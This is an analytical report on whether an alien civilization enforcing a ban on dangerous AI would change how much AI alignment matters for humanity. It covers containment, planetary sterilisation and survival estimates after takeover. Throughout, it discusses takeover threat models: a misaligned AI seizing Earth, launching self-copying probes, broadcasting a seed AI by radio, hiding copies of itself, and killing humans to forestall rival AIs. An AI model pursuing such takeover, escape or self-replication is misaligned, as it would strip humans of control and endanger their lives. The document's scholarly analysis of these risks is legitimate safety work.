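# Whether alien enforcement against misaligned AI would lower or raise the stakes of alignment for humanity

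## What an alien interdict on dangerous AI would be

An alien interdict on dangerous AI is a hypothetical ban that an older civilization would impose on younger ones by force. It might forbid all expansion beyond the home planet or only certain technologies, and it would stop an AI that had escaped its makers' control from traveling to other stars. The enforcer is whoever upholds the ban, either a living civilization or a network of machines left behind to do so.

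The idea combines two literatures that are rarely discussed together. Astronomers have long asked why aliens don't seem to have come here, since the galaxy is old enough for a civilization to have crossed it many times over. Some answer that aliens did come and are staying hidden. AI safety researchers worry that people will build machines more capable than themselves and fail to give them the right goals. If aliens are watching, that failure would be a problem for them too. Nobody knows of any such watchers, so this report asks whether aligning AI would matter more or less for humanity if an alien enforcer existed.

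### Why a misaligned AI would leave Earth

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers and other humans want, and alignment is the work of preventing that conflict. A takeover happens when a misaligned AI gains lasting control of Earth, whether or not humans survive.

The usual argument that such a system would head into space is that more matter and energy help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals share a reason to acquire them. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017), the physicist S. Jay Olson describes a generic superintelligent AI as having a model of itself, a model of the world, a quantity to maximise and no other goals. Unless its designers take explicit care to prevent it, extreme expansion is a good way to increase that quantity. Olson adds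 that even if most advanced species had renounced worldly gain, their accidents with AI could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe. An older civilization would then have reason to monitor peaceful neighbours as well as warlike ones. These arguments infer behaviour from goals, since nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, and they would not apply to a system with modest or bounded aims.

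Most of these scenarios use self-replicating probes, often called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that copy themselves. Such a probe lands, builds what it needs from local material, makes copies and sends them on. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that a probe moving at one percent of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. A ten-kilogram probe at that speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collector at Earth's distance from the Sun could gather in less than a day. The copying need not be perfect, since Ivliev estimates that even two or three successors per arrival would produce between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. In Olson's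 essay *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not*, faster probes occupy the whole Milky Way in under a million years and the local group of galaxies in 20 million.

Because space is expanding, a civilization starting from Earth could never settle most of the universe. The stars and galaxies it could settle make up the reachable cosmos. Olson puts its boundary at about 16.7 billion light-years, measured in today's distances, for a traveller arbitrarily close to the speed of light. The radius is proportional to the traveller's speed, so at half the speed of light the reachable volume is an eighth as large.

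Older civilizations can further shrink the volume of space humanity could reach without forbidding anything. Suppose that as Earth's probes left, astronomers saw a rival starting to expand three billion light-years away, and that both sides travelled at nine tenths of the speed of light. By the time that light reached Earth, the rival would already have covered nine tenths of the distance. By Olson's formula, Earth would then get about 6 percent of the volume it would have had alone. Such rivals only get there first, whereas an interdict could close off space that nobody is using.

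### From the zoo to the quarantine

The idea of an interdict began as an answer to the question of why we see no sign of other civilizations. *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), from the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, retells the argument that Michael Hart and Frank Tipler made famous. If even one civilization had decided to send out probes, those probes should have reached every star by now. Hart and Tipler concluded that no other civilization exists.

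In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John A. Ball had already proposed a different reading, that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and has set Earth aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. He called this the only way to understand the apparent lack of interaction (quoted in Nielsen 2015, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*). He was less categorical in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1985), which listed ten possible answers, from an empty galaxy to an omnipotent god, and included the zoo in two of them. In Ball's account, the zoo's keepers watch discreetly and do not interfere. One reason, which he took from earlier work by Kuiper and Morris, is that full contact would cut short humanity's own development by giving it everything worth discovering.

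Ball also remarked that if aliens could easily destroy humanity and have not done so, either humans are worth more to them alive or humans do little harm to whatever the aliens are doing. The second reason could cease to hold if humanity were about to release self-copying machines, which would threaten its neighbours in a way that building radio telescopes does not.

The idea takes its name from Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis of 1987, which proposed that the oldest civilizations settled the Galaxy long ago and leave planets with life alone, valuing them more as sources of information than as territory. The Argentine radio astronomer Guillermo Lemarchand derived a similar policy from ethics in *Speculations on the First Contact* (2000). He argued that a society with superior science and inferior morals is unstable and will destroy itself, so the societies that last must have undergone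 a moral change. He modelled this change on Kant's principle of respecting the wills of others, and thought these societies would extend that respect to their neighbours. He called the resulting rule of noninterference the Lex Galactica, or galactic quarantine. In practice, it mainly means that older societies withhold knowledge that a less mature one could use to destroy itself.

Ball, Fogg and Lemarchand all put the restraint on the older civilizations, and Lemarchand's "quarantine" has no guards. Ball's zoo has no fence to keep humanity in, because in 1973 nobody supposed that we were about to leave. Lemarchand's older civilizations would not necessarily help a planet in trouble, either. He wrote that humanity has to solve its own problems and should not look to the sky for the answers. His later essay *Counting on Beauty* (2008) adds a Principle of Universal Fraternity, under which advanced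 societies help other species develop their potential, but he did not work out how much they could help before breaking the rule against interference.

A rule of this kind works only if every civilization keeps it. Duncan Forgan's *Spatio-Temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis* (2011) calls this the problem of uniform motive, since a single civilization that disagreed with a no-contact rule could break it. One solution, which Forgan takes from a colleague named Hair, relies on seniority. If the first civilization in the Galaxy had a long enough head start on the second, it could be present at the beginning of each later one and guide it into a common culture. Uniformity would then come from the first civilization's age and power rather than chance agreement, and a civilization enforcing an interdict on AI would need the same head start.

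### The danger that travels outward

None of these proposals explains why an older civilization would use force against a younger one. One reason comes from Carl Sagan and William Newman's 1983 reply to Tipler about probes, summarised in Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012). They argued that probes that copy themselves without limit would behave like a disease, endangering the species that built them and every species they met. Such probes should by now have consumed so much of the Galaxy's raw material that astronomers could hardly miss them. Since astronomers see no such thing, Sagan and Newman inferred that intelligent species recognise the danger and refuse to build these machines. The inference depends on an assumed rate of copying much higher than Tipler's, so it is weaker for slow or limited probes.

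Sagan and Newman's answer was self-restraint, but a single reckless builder is enough to defeat it. Misaligned AI makes self-restraint even less reliable, because a species could resolve never to release self-copying probes and then lose control of an AI that releases them anyway. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists self-replicating machines among the threats that could ruin a galaxy-spanning civilization, and treats preventing them as essential to that civilization's survival. A society that reasons this way has a motive to police its neighbours for its own protection, which may or may not protect the neighbours too.

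### Quiet expansionists

The philosopher Magnus Vinding gives the fullest recent account of who might do the policing. He calls his hypothetical aliens quiet expansionists and proposes them as an alternative to the "grabby aliens" of Robin Hanson and colleagues, which spread quickly, visibly remake the space they occupy and stop new life from arising there. Vinding's aliens spread just as widely but leave no marks that a distant astronomer could see. They let life and even civilizations develop in their territory, but prevent any newcomer from growing powerful enough to rival them. They could therefore be here already, with long experience of civilizations at humanity's stage.

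Vinding suggests several motives, which could operate together, for conquering a large part of the universe and leaving it looking untouched. A civilization spread thinly might find it easier to avoid internal drift and conflict. Young civilizations might be worth studying. Staying hidden is prudent for anyone unsure who else is out there, even without proof that the others are hostile. Staying quiet might also be a stable bargain among powers, much as states mostly leave international waters alone because they expect a coalition to punish whoever seizes them.

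Vinding replies to the objection that some faction would always break ranks by arguing that a large majority could chase down a few defectors. The earliest expansionist civilization in a region could also impose its rule over a volume perhaps a billion light-years or more across, whatever later arrivals preferred, which is a larger version of the head start Hair describes. Vinding thinks the model deserves more attention than it gets but does not claim that it is true.

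In Vinding's model, power triggers the enforcers. AI plays no part in his description of the ban, and an AI that served humanity perfectly and made it powerful would be as much of a rival to them as one that had wiped humanity out.

### What an enforcer would do and what it would forbid

An enforcer could try to prevent a rival from emerging through containment, retaliation or rescue, with very different results for Earth. Containment stops an AI from leaving the Solar System but does not undo or prevent any harm it does on Earth. Retaliation destroys Earth's civilization or all its life, as a punishment or as a precaution against a second attempt. Rescue means stepping in early enough to save humanity from the takeover itself. An enforcer might combine these or move from one to another, for instance by containing an AI for a century and then sterilising the planet it sits on. The labels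 describe what happens to Earth, not why the enforcer acts. A kindly enforcer that arrived late might manage only containment, and a selfish one might carry out a rescue because acting early took the fewest resources.

The ban could also be either total or selective. A total ban forbids any settlement from Earth beyond some boundary, whoever or whatever attempts it. A selective ban forbids only misaligned expansion, so a humanity that had solved alignment could still settle space. Alignment therefore decides whether humanity gets the reachable cosmos under a selective ban, but not under a total ban, which keeps out both humans and rogue AI. Vinding's quiet expansionists, who object to rivals as such, would impose something close to a total ban, though they might tolerate a few settlements that stayed weak.

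A selective ban is harder to enforce because the enforcer has to distinguish acceptable expansion from unacceptable expansion. It might look for features that engineers have proposed. Alex Ellery, in *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), describes a built-in counter modelled on the Hayflick limit, the number of times an ordinary animal cell can divide before it stops. When the count ran out, the probe's memory would degrade and copying would end. Cancer cells sometimes evade the biological limit, and Ellery grants that runaway copying requires further layers of protection that nobody has yet explored. Ivliev also distinguishes unconstrained replication from a slow, auditable kind in which the launching civilization keeps the authority to shut down every probe.

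These are marks of control, which is only part of alignment. "Misaligned" describes a conflict with human wishes, which an enforcer may not share or care about. A human government could send out perfectly obedient probes to seize every planet they found, and the enforcer would have good reason to stop them. Conversely, an AI that had overthrown its makers might want nothing more than a single asteroid. In practice, a selective ban would more likely apply to expansion that the enforcer considers dangerous, which only partly overlaps with misaligned expansion.

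### What counts as the stakes

The stakes of alignment are the value of the future if alignment succeeds minus its value if alignment fails. An enforcer can change the stakes by making failure better or worse, or by making success worth less. A total ban makes success worth less because it keeps humanity from settling other stars even if humanity does everything right. An enforcer that lowered the value of both futures by the same amount would leave the stakes unchanged, however much harm it did. The stakes also don't depend on how likely failure is. An enforcer that made takeovers rarer would lower the expected loss, but each remaining failure could still destroy as much value as before.

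The size of the difference depends on which lives and places are counted. Most people would begin with the people alive now and their descendants, some of whom might survive a takeover, in good conditions or bad. Other life on Earth should be counted separately, because an AI could eliminate humans and leave the forests and whales, while alien retaliation might destroy everything. The reachable cosmos matters because it could be filled with flourishing lives, machinery that experiences nothing, or more suffering than Earth could hold. It is so large that, if counted at full weight, it far outweighs the rest.

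Harm to alien life matters here, though ordinary discussions of AI risk can leave it out, because an enforcer is itself alien life and may have neighbours. A misaligned AI that spread beyond Earth could do to them what it had done to humans. Someone who cares only about humanity can ignore that loss, but for someone who cares about minds wherever they occur, preventing it is a benefit of enforcement even if no humans survive to see it.

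## The view that an interdict limits damage to the cosmos and leaves humanity's fate unchanged

The least an enforcer could do is keep a misaligned AI from leaving the Solar System. Four premises support the view that this would protect the rest of the cosmos and do nothing for humanity:

1. The enforcer would detect an AI that tried to expand beyond the Solar System.
2. The enforcer could defeat a young AI, meaning one that had only Earth and its surroundings to draw on.
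3. The enforcer cares about its own region and is indifferent to who rules Earth.
4. A misaligned AI could complete a takeover on Earth before it sent anything to the stars.

If all of this is true, humans lose control of Earth just as they would without alien enforcement, but the AI conquers nothing beyond the Solar System.

An interdict would not benefit humans because the AI would probably take over Earth before the enforcer acted. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so a probe travelling at one percent of the speed of light would take over four hundred years to reach it. An AI would also need factories, energy and freedom from interference before it could launch many probes, and the obvious way to get them is to take over the planet. An enforcer that waited for a launch would arrive too late to save the people on Earth.

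The enforcer's military advantage would come from its age. Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, notes that civilizations could differ in age by billions of years. A civilization 100 light-years away that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light would need only a thousand years to get here, so Turchin puts the chance of finding it between its first launch and its arrival at about one in five million. A civilization close enough to police the Solar System has therefore probably been here for a very long time. Its head start would matter less if technology has a limit that a superintelligent AI could reach within a few years, but the enforcer would still have the resources of many stars, while the AI would have those of one.

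An enforcer that didn't care about humans might still save them by accident. Turchin argues that a hidden alien AI would have to prevent humanity from creating self-improving AI, purely to protect itself from future adversaries. The containment view therefore requires an enforcer that lets people build an AI but objects to it spreading beyond its home.

Containment could also leave humans slightly worse off than no enforcement. An AI free to expand across the galaxy would give up very little by leaving Earth alone, but Earth would be a larger share of the resources available to an AI confined to the Solar System. An AI with a faint preference for keeping humans alive might therefore spare them in the first case but not in the second. This is a guess about the motives of a system nobody has built, but it is a reason to treat the claim that humanity's fate is unchanged as an approximation.

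### Capped harm and lost potential

A misaligned AI that spread through space would do harm there and take the place of whatever humans might have built. Containing it would prevent most of the harm but would not restore the future humanity had lost.

The harm from an AI's expansion would fall largely on aliens. Turchin uses the term "a-risk" for an event in which humans cause the extinction of aliens or prevent them from ever appearing, and he lists an AI expanding from Earth as one of the main ways this could happen. He considers such an event morally worse than human extinction because it would kill many more sentient beings. An expanding AI might also create minds that suffer. An enforcer that stopped the AI at the edge of the Solar System would limit all of this harm to what it could do with one star and its planets. That could still be a great deal of harm over billions of years, but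 only a tiny fraction of what the same AI could do with millions of galaxies.

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, the AI researcher Nate Soares (2022) is mainly concerned with the future that humanity could lose. He hopes humans will create new kinds of minds, explore the galaxies with them and meet aliens who change their ideas of what is good. If an AI takeover kills everyone, containing the AI afterwards leaves those galaxies intact but with no humans to settle them. If some people survive under the AI's rule, the blockade confines them too.

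The value of containment therefore depends on what the AI would have done with the space. Soares expects misaligned AI to turn the reachable universe into a "valueless wasteland", for instance by filling it with tiny molecular shapes that experience nothing. He ranks such a universe as no worse than an empty one, so anyone who agrees with him should think that an interdict achieves little if the protected space then stays empty. Containment is worth much more if the AI would have filled the space with suffering, or if someone else would have put it to good use.

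### When the ban applies to everyone

Under a total ban, the rest of the cosmos would be the same whether alignment succeeded or failed, so only what happens at home would be at stake.

For anyone who gives the reachable cosmos full weight, this reduction in the stakes is enormous, but it does not make AI safer for humanity. A total ban on expansion improves the outcome of failure only to the extent that the AI's expansion would have been worse than no expansion. The rest of the reduction comes from success being worth less. The ban would leave people on Earth in exactly the same danger and take away most of what they could have gained by avoiding it.

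People who care mainly about those alive today and their near descendants would see almost no change in the stakes. Nobody now living was going to settle another galaxy, and a takeover would harm these generations as much with the ban as without it.

An enforcer might well prefer to ban all expansion from Earth. Turchin considers such expansion a danger to aliens whether or not the AI behind it is friendly. He adds that settlers could prevent alien life from appearing just by using the planets where it would have evolved. An enforcer worried about that would have little reason to ask whether the settlers' AI was aligned.

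### Who would get the space

Containing an AI could leave space for other civilizations to settle eventually. Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) estimated how much of the universe they would take.

Finnveden starts from the self-indication assumption, under which people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all possible observers. This makes universes with more people in our position more probable, and those are the universes where civilizations are common.

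The absence of visitors, by contrast, implies that very few planets can produce a civilization that spreads between galaxies. Finnveden assumes that probes can travel at 80 percent of the speed of light, and calculates that civilizations from about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets would have had time to reach our galaxy, yet none seems to have done so. When he combines the two considerations, his median estimate is that a given planet has a 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ probability of producing such a civilization. We would then expect about 0.7 arrivals by now, so the chance that none has arrived is roughly even. Such civilizations would be about as common as they could be without one having reached us.

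He then simulated how civilizations would spread from about 100,000 random points in space, with each point going to whoever reached it first. On average, 95 percent of the universe that Earth's probes could reach would already have owners when the probes arrived, which for the most distant galaxies would be billions of years from now. Earth's civilization would be first to the remaining 5 percent. At the median estimate, Earth gets only 0.5 percent. The average is ten times higher because Earth would get a much larger share if civilizations turned out to be rarer.

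In his summary, Finnveden estimates that without us, other civilizations would eventually have reached around 70 percent of Earth's share and the other 30 percent would have stayed empty. The main calculation in the body of the essay gives 64 and 36 percent. When he varied his assumptions about planet formation, travel and how long intelligence takes to evolve, the first figure ranged from 49 to 81 percent. A reader who had worked on a related problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted the rough scale of the results but doubted the exact numbers. Finnveden replied that he had little confidence in his estimate of how rare civilizations are, but more confidence that aliens would occupy between 30 and 95 percent of space in our absence.

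The self-indication assumption is controversial. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence that life is common, because a large enough universe would contain someone like us anyway. In 2018, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew no special conclusion from our existence and found, as Finnveden reports, that life is probably very uncommon. In that case, no one would use most of the space that a contained AI left free. Finnveden replies that several theories of rational choice lead to the same practical advice as the self-indication assumption, at least for people who want to maximise total value. If civilizations are common, many copies of us face the same decision and will make it the same way, so the decision matters more. The dispute is still open, so *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a later and more comprehensive study from the Center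 on Long-Term Risk, considers both assumptions and the decision-theoretic approach.

Finnveden also gives a formula for how rival claims to space affect the stakes. The expected value of the far future is *sp*(*v* − *qa*), where *s* is the volume of space that Earth's civilization is likely to get, *p* is the chance that it survives long enough to get it, and *v* is the value of each unit of that volume if Earth's civilization controls it. The fraction of the volume that would otherwise have gone to aliens is *q*, and *a* is the value of each unit if aliens control it.

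Finnveden expects an unaligned AI to colonise space too, so without an interdict aliens lose the same territory whether alignment succeeds or fails, and their loss doesn't affect the stakes. Per unit of volume, the cosmic stakes are then *v* minus the value of whatever the AI does with the space. Under a selective interdict, a contained AI takes no territory and aliens get their share, so the cosmic stakes become *v* − *qa*.

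Suppose that the AI's use of space would be worth nothing and that *q* is 0.64, as in Finnveden's main calculation. The effect of the interdict then depends on how good alien settlement would be:

| Value of alien settlement | Cosmic stakes, as a share of the stakes without an interdict |
|---|---|
| As good as human settlement | 36% |
| Half as good | 68% |
| Worth nothing | 100% |
| As harmful as human settlement is good | 164% |

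These match Finnveden's figures for the value of preventing human extinction, with some rounding, because an extinct humanity and a contained AI leave the same space for others. In the last row, an interdict raises the stakes because it would leave the space to aliens who do harm with it.

Soares expects a random alien species to do far better with the universe than a misaligned AI would and, with less confidence, far worse than humans would. He also makes what he calls a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If that is even roughly right, some of the neighbours that might settle the space instead of us could be misaligned AIs, unless the enforcer contained them too.

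### How far away the neighbours are

Soares bases his own estimate of the distance to other civilizations on how early humans appeared. If intelligent life is very rare, humans could have appeared at almost any time when the chemistry for life existed. If it evolves easily, expansionist civilizations soon take all the resources, so any species that appears has to appear early. Humans seem to be early, which Soares treats as weak to moderate evidence that life evolves easily.

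He suggests that intelligence might still have evolved on Earth about 100 million years earlier if dinosaurs had not delayed it. Expansionist aliens within 100 million light-years, spreading at a good fraction of the speed of light, could have used that time to reach Earth and consume it. Since they haven't, he concludes that the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away. This leaves a sphere around Earth, roughly 250 million light-years in radius, whose fate depends on whether humanity's AI is aligned.

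Finnveden's estimate leaves humanity far more galaxies than Soares's does. Finnveden's simulation covers a sphere 40 billion light-years in radius that contains about 400 billion galaxies. At that density, Soares's sphere holds about 100,000. Earth's average share in Finnveden's model is 5 percent of a region about ten billion light-years in radius, or some 300 million galaxies. The two estimates are compatible, because Soares's is a rough minimum and Finnveden's is an average that includes some very empty universes. On either one, humanity would still have at least 100,000 galaxies to lose under a total ban. Finnveden considers losing 95 percent of the reachable universe mostly negligible for choosing which causes to work on, because people's uncertainty about the size of the future spans tens of orders of magnitude.

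Neither estimate establishes where an enforcer would be. Finnveden sets aside the possibility that aliens are here and undetectable. Soares infers that aliens are far away because nobody has consumed Earth, but Magnus Vinding's quiet expansionists would have chosen not to consume it. If such a civilization already controls the region, it decides who may use the space, and the share that would go to others could be anything from nearly all to nothing.

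Ordinary neighbours would still limit an AI from Earth without meaning to enforce anything. Soares expects the wasteland to extend only as far as the borders that distant alien superintelligences defend. Olson calculated that if two rivals started expanding three billion light-years away, at right angles to each other in our sky, and everyone travelled at more than about 76 percent of the speed of light, a civilization from Earth would run into one or the other whichever way it went. These borders would come far too late to protect anything nearby, because an AI expanding at 80 percent of the speed of light would take about 300 million years to reach the edge of Soares's sphere.

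An interdict prevents less damage if distant civilizations can defend themselves. An enforcer at the edge of the Solar System would then save only the space between here and their borders, along with any life inside it. That region is vast, but much smaller than the whole reachable cosmos. It is uncertain whether those borders would hold. Finnveden cites Phil Torres's argument that civilizations would attack their neighbours to avoid being attacked first, and Anders Sandberg's suggestion that defenders might be able to destroy everything they hold, leaving an attacker with nothing to gain.

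### What a blockade lets through

The containment view also assumes that an AI has to travel to do harm elsewhere, but Turchin describes a way for one to spread by radio. He calls it a SETI-attack, after the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In his scenario, a distant alien AI sends out a beacon to attract attention, followed by pictures that teach a language. It then sends bait, such as a promise of advanced technology, and a blueprint for a simple computer. Finally, it sends a program for that computer, a "seed AI" that learns rapidly while keeping its original goals. If the recipients build the computer and run the program, the AI can turn their planet into another transmitter and repeat the process.

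Turchin presents this as a threat to Earth, but it would work equally well in the opposite direction. A misaligned AI that could not get a ship past the enforcer could still broadcast copies of itself. The enforcer could not catch up with the message, since nothing travels faster than light. It could drown out the signal or warn the recipients, but to do either it would need a presence near every civilization that might be listening, a much larger commitment than guarding one planetary system.

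Such an attack would have few possible victims at any one time, because it requires recipients that have radio telescopes and computers but no advanced AI of their own to protect them. Turchin thinks Earth's vulnerable period is the first half of the twenty-first century. A contained AI could keep transmitting for millions of years while other species reached the same stage, but its range would be limited. Turchin imagines messages that are readable from as far as a billion light-years away, but he supposes that their senders have converted an entire galaxy into a screen, which an AI with one star could not do. Radio would therefore increase the harm a contained AI could do to the cosmos, but that harm would still be limited. It would be greatest where young civilizations are common.

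Other dangers could get past a blockade. Turchin cites a calculation that a one-tonne projectile at 99 percent of the speed of light would strike with the energy of 130 gigatons of explosive, about twenty times humanity's nuclear arsenal. An enforcer would have very little time to intercept it. He also mentions physics experiments that might trigger a collapse of the vacuum. Nobody knows whether such a collapse is possible, but it would spread at the speed of light, so no blockade could stop it.

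An enforcer that took these dangers seriously would have to disable the AI on Earth or prevent people from building it, and the crudest way to do either is to destroy the planet.

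## The view that an interdict adds the destruction of Earth to the cost of failure

An enforcer that destroyed Earth to stop an AI would protect its neighbours at least as well as a blockade, but would also destroy whatever the AI had left behind. On this view, an interdict makes failure worse for humanity, because people who lost control of an AI could also lose their planet. Even people who want to warn aliens about Earth's AI concede that any watchers might stop it peacefully or by killing everyone on Earth.

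The aliens need not be cruel, since the strongest version of the argument assumes that they care about everyone. That version was developed with an expanding humanity in mind, not an AI that humans had built.

### Why impartial aliens might strike first

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) sorts the possible outcomes of contact into beneficial, neutral and harmful, without estimating how likely each is. It distinguishes selfish aliens, who value only their own lives and welfare, from universalists, who value life and welfare wherever they occur. A universalist civilization that valued happiness would give human happiness the same weight as its own.

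Humans tend to associate such impartiality with peace, but Baum and his co-authors think this is because humans are so alike. Aliens might find they could produce more of what they value by removing humanity and using its resources differently. Even aliens who valued civilizations for their own sake, and wanted as many or as wide a variety as possible, might sacrifice one to save several others.

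The argument for a pre-emptive strike assumes that humanity's technological weakness may be temporary. Aliens who saw how quickly humans have expanded on Earth and how many species they have destroyed might expect humans to treat other civilizations the same way. They would prefer humanity to change course and survive, but if they doubted that it could, they might destroy it to protect everyone else. They would have reason to act early, because a civilization becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Baum and colleagues suggest that the danger of such a strike may be starting now, since greenhouse gases are changing Earth's atmosphere in ways that distant astronomers could detect.

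The paper cites as a precedent the argument, which some people already make, that Earth's ecosystems would be better off with far fewer humans, or none. This shows that impartial principles can lead people to recommend harm to their own species, but it is weak evidence of what an alien government would do. The paper also gives reasons to expect cooperation, including the possibility that aggressive civilizations tend to destroy themselves before they grow old. It claims only that a pre-emptive strike is plausible enough to "give us pause" about expansion.

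### From a dangerous species to a dangerous machine

Baum and colleagues imagine a benevolent alien civilization losing control of an AI, which probably destroys humanity while pursuing whatever goal it happens to have. If humans lose control of an AI instead, the aliens face the same danger from Earth, however peaceful its people are.

Aliens would have less reason to hope that a misaligned AI would change course than that humans would. Humans sometimes repeal laws, sign treaties and abandon ambitions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a widely held view that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible, because nobody could regain control of it or change its goals. An enforcer that accepted this view would gain little by waiting to see whether the AI reformed. The enforcer might also have less time to act, since an AI could industrialize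 much faster than humans did.

The argument is also weaker when the threat is an AI rather than humanity itself. If humanity is the threat, aliens cannot remove it without destroying the civilization. But an AI is separate from the people who made it, and they may be its first victims. An enforcer that valued civilizations would therefore want to destroy the AI and spare the people, so it would need a further reason to destroy the planet.

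The alien enforcers might have a reason to destroy Earth. The AI could have hidden so many copies of itself that only destroying the planet would be certain to remove them all. Any surviving humans might also build another AI. In Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, an AI has a similar motive for killing humans, because the next superintelligence they build could become its rival.

The enforcer might also lack a precise weapon. Turchin suggests that the one-tonne projectile described earlier could spread enough radioactive material to kill the whole biosphere. That may be too pessimistic, because the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs released far more energy, though without the radioactivity, and many species survived it.

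An enforcer's values would also affect how much of Earth it was willing to destroy. Baum and colleagues describe aliens who value ecosystems and might remove humans to save the rest of life on Earth. Such aliens would have good reason to choose a weapon that spared the forests and oceans. An enforcer concerned only with its own safety might sterilise Earth so that no later species could build misaligned AI there.

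### What a strike could still destroy

The main objection to this view is that destroying Earth would do humanity no further harm if an AI takeover had already killed everyone and stripped the planet.

The objection is sound, and it limits how much a strike can add to the stakes. This calculation leaves out space beyond the Solar System. Suppose Earth's future is worth *A* if alignment succeeds, *F* if alignment fails and nobody attacks, and zero if Earth is sterilised. Without an enforcer, the stakes are *A* − *F*. If an enforcer has probability *r* of sterilising Earth after a failure, they become *A* − (1 − *r*)*F*, an increase of *rF*. If the AI would have left nothing of value, *F* is zero and the enforcer adds nothing to the stakes. If the AI would have kept survivors in misery, *F* could be negative, and a strike would make failure less bad.

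Any survivors would be the most obvious loss, and they would matter for more than their numbers. According to an analysis in Scientific American, a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A strike that killed those 800,000 would cause about one ten-thousandth as many deaths as the pathogen, but it would eliminate any chance of recovery. That chance would exist only if the AI let the survivors rebuild or stopped functioning.

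The harm done by the strike would also depend on its timing. If an AI's factories made the planet uninhabitable over several decades, an enforcer that attacked in the first year would kill billions of people. Many of them would have died soon anyway, so they would lose only the years until then. People the AI would have kept alive would lose the rest of their lives, and humanity would lose any descendants they might have had.

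The loss of other life on Earth is separate from the loss of humanity, and its size depends on how the AI behaves. An AI that killed humans with an engineered disease and had modest industrial needs might leave most of the biosphere intact, but one that expanded its industry as fast as possible probably would not. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* predicts that an AI would either burn the biosphere for fuel or let it freeze after enclosing the Sun to collect its energy. By his half-remembered estimate, burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. If his prediction is right, there would be little life left on Earth for an enforcer to destroy.

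Sterilisation would also remove the chance that another intelligent species evolves. The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make Earth too hot for complex life in roughly a billion years. Humans evolved about 600 million years after the first animals, so if animals survive, there may be time for intelligence to evolve again. There may not be enough time if only microbes deep underground survive, because complex life took billions of years to appear the first time. Nobody knows how likely intelligence is to evolve again, even under good conditions.

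A second intelligent species would also need the AI to be gone or willing to tolerate it. The loss of that possible species therefore matters most when comparing an attack that destroys only the AI with one that sterilises the planet. Aliens who wanted to maximise the number of civilisations would have a reason to choose the more precise attack even if every human were already dead.

### Whether humans would survive a takeover

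Most people would care more about a strike killing anyone who had survived the misaligned AI than about anything else it destroyed. How many people would survive is one of the sharper disagreements in AI safety.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that if misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at around 25 percent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

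He starts from the premise that AIs with complete power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion. But sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a slight motive might be enough for them to do it. An AI could acquire such a motive through training, or because someone else, such as aliens it met later, would reward it for keeping humans alive.

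Greenblatt guesses that AIs would have at least a small motive of this kind in about 85 percent of takeovers. He allows a 20 percent chance that this motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or competing with one another. After adjusting for the possibility of stronger motives, he estimates a 15 percent chance that industrial expansion causes extinction. He adds about 4 percentage points for AIs that want to kill people and about 5 for deaths during the takeover, since an AI that had not yet secured control might kill people to improve its odds.

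These estimates cover only humans, not other life. An AI with a very weak motive might keep people in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, or scan their brains and run them as software. Saving the whole planet would take more resources than saving its people, although Greenblatt thinks even that would probably take less than a billionth of what the AI has.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a powerful AI wouldn't be likely to keep humans alive just because doing so would take little of its energy. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they calculate that eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive. That is trivial for an AI that can harvest a star, but the AI would use the energy this way only if it preferred that to everything else it could do with it. Similarly,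 most people could easily feed the nearest anthill but never do.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI that cared slightly about humans would treat them well. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that the AI's other preferences would distort its concern. It might edit people to make them more agreeable, hold them forever to the values of the 2020s, or grant their wishes without safeguards until somebody wished for everyone's destruction. They offer these as illustrations and think an AI would probably not care about humans at all.

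Vladimir Nesov is more hopeful in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He thinks humanity will probably survive but permanently lose almost all of the reachable cosmos. AIs trained on human writing might regard people as humans would regard a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which most of us would save from extinction if we could do so easily and safely. Farm animals suffer because their owners profit from them, but a superintelligence would have nothing to gain from exploiting humans. Humanity could live very well on its small share of resources. If Nesov is right, a strike after a takeover would destroy a comfortable civilization with a long future.

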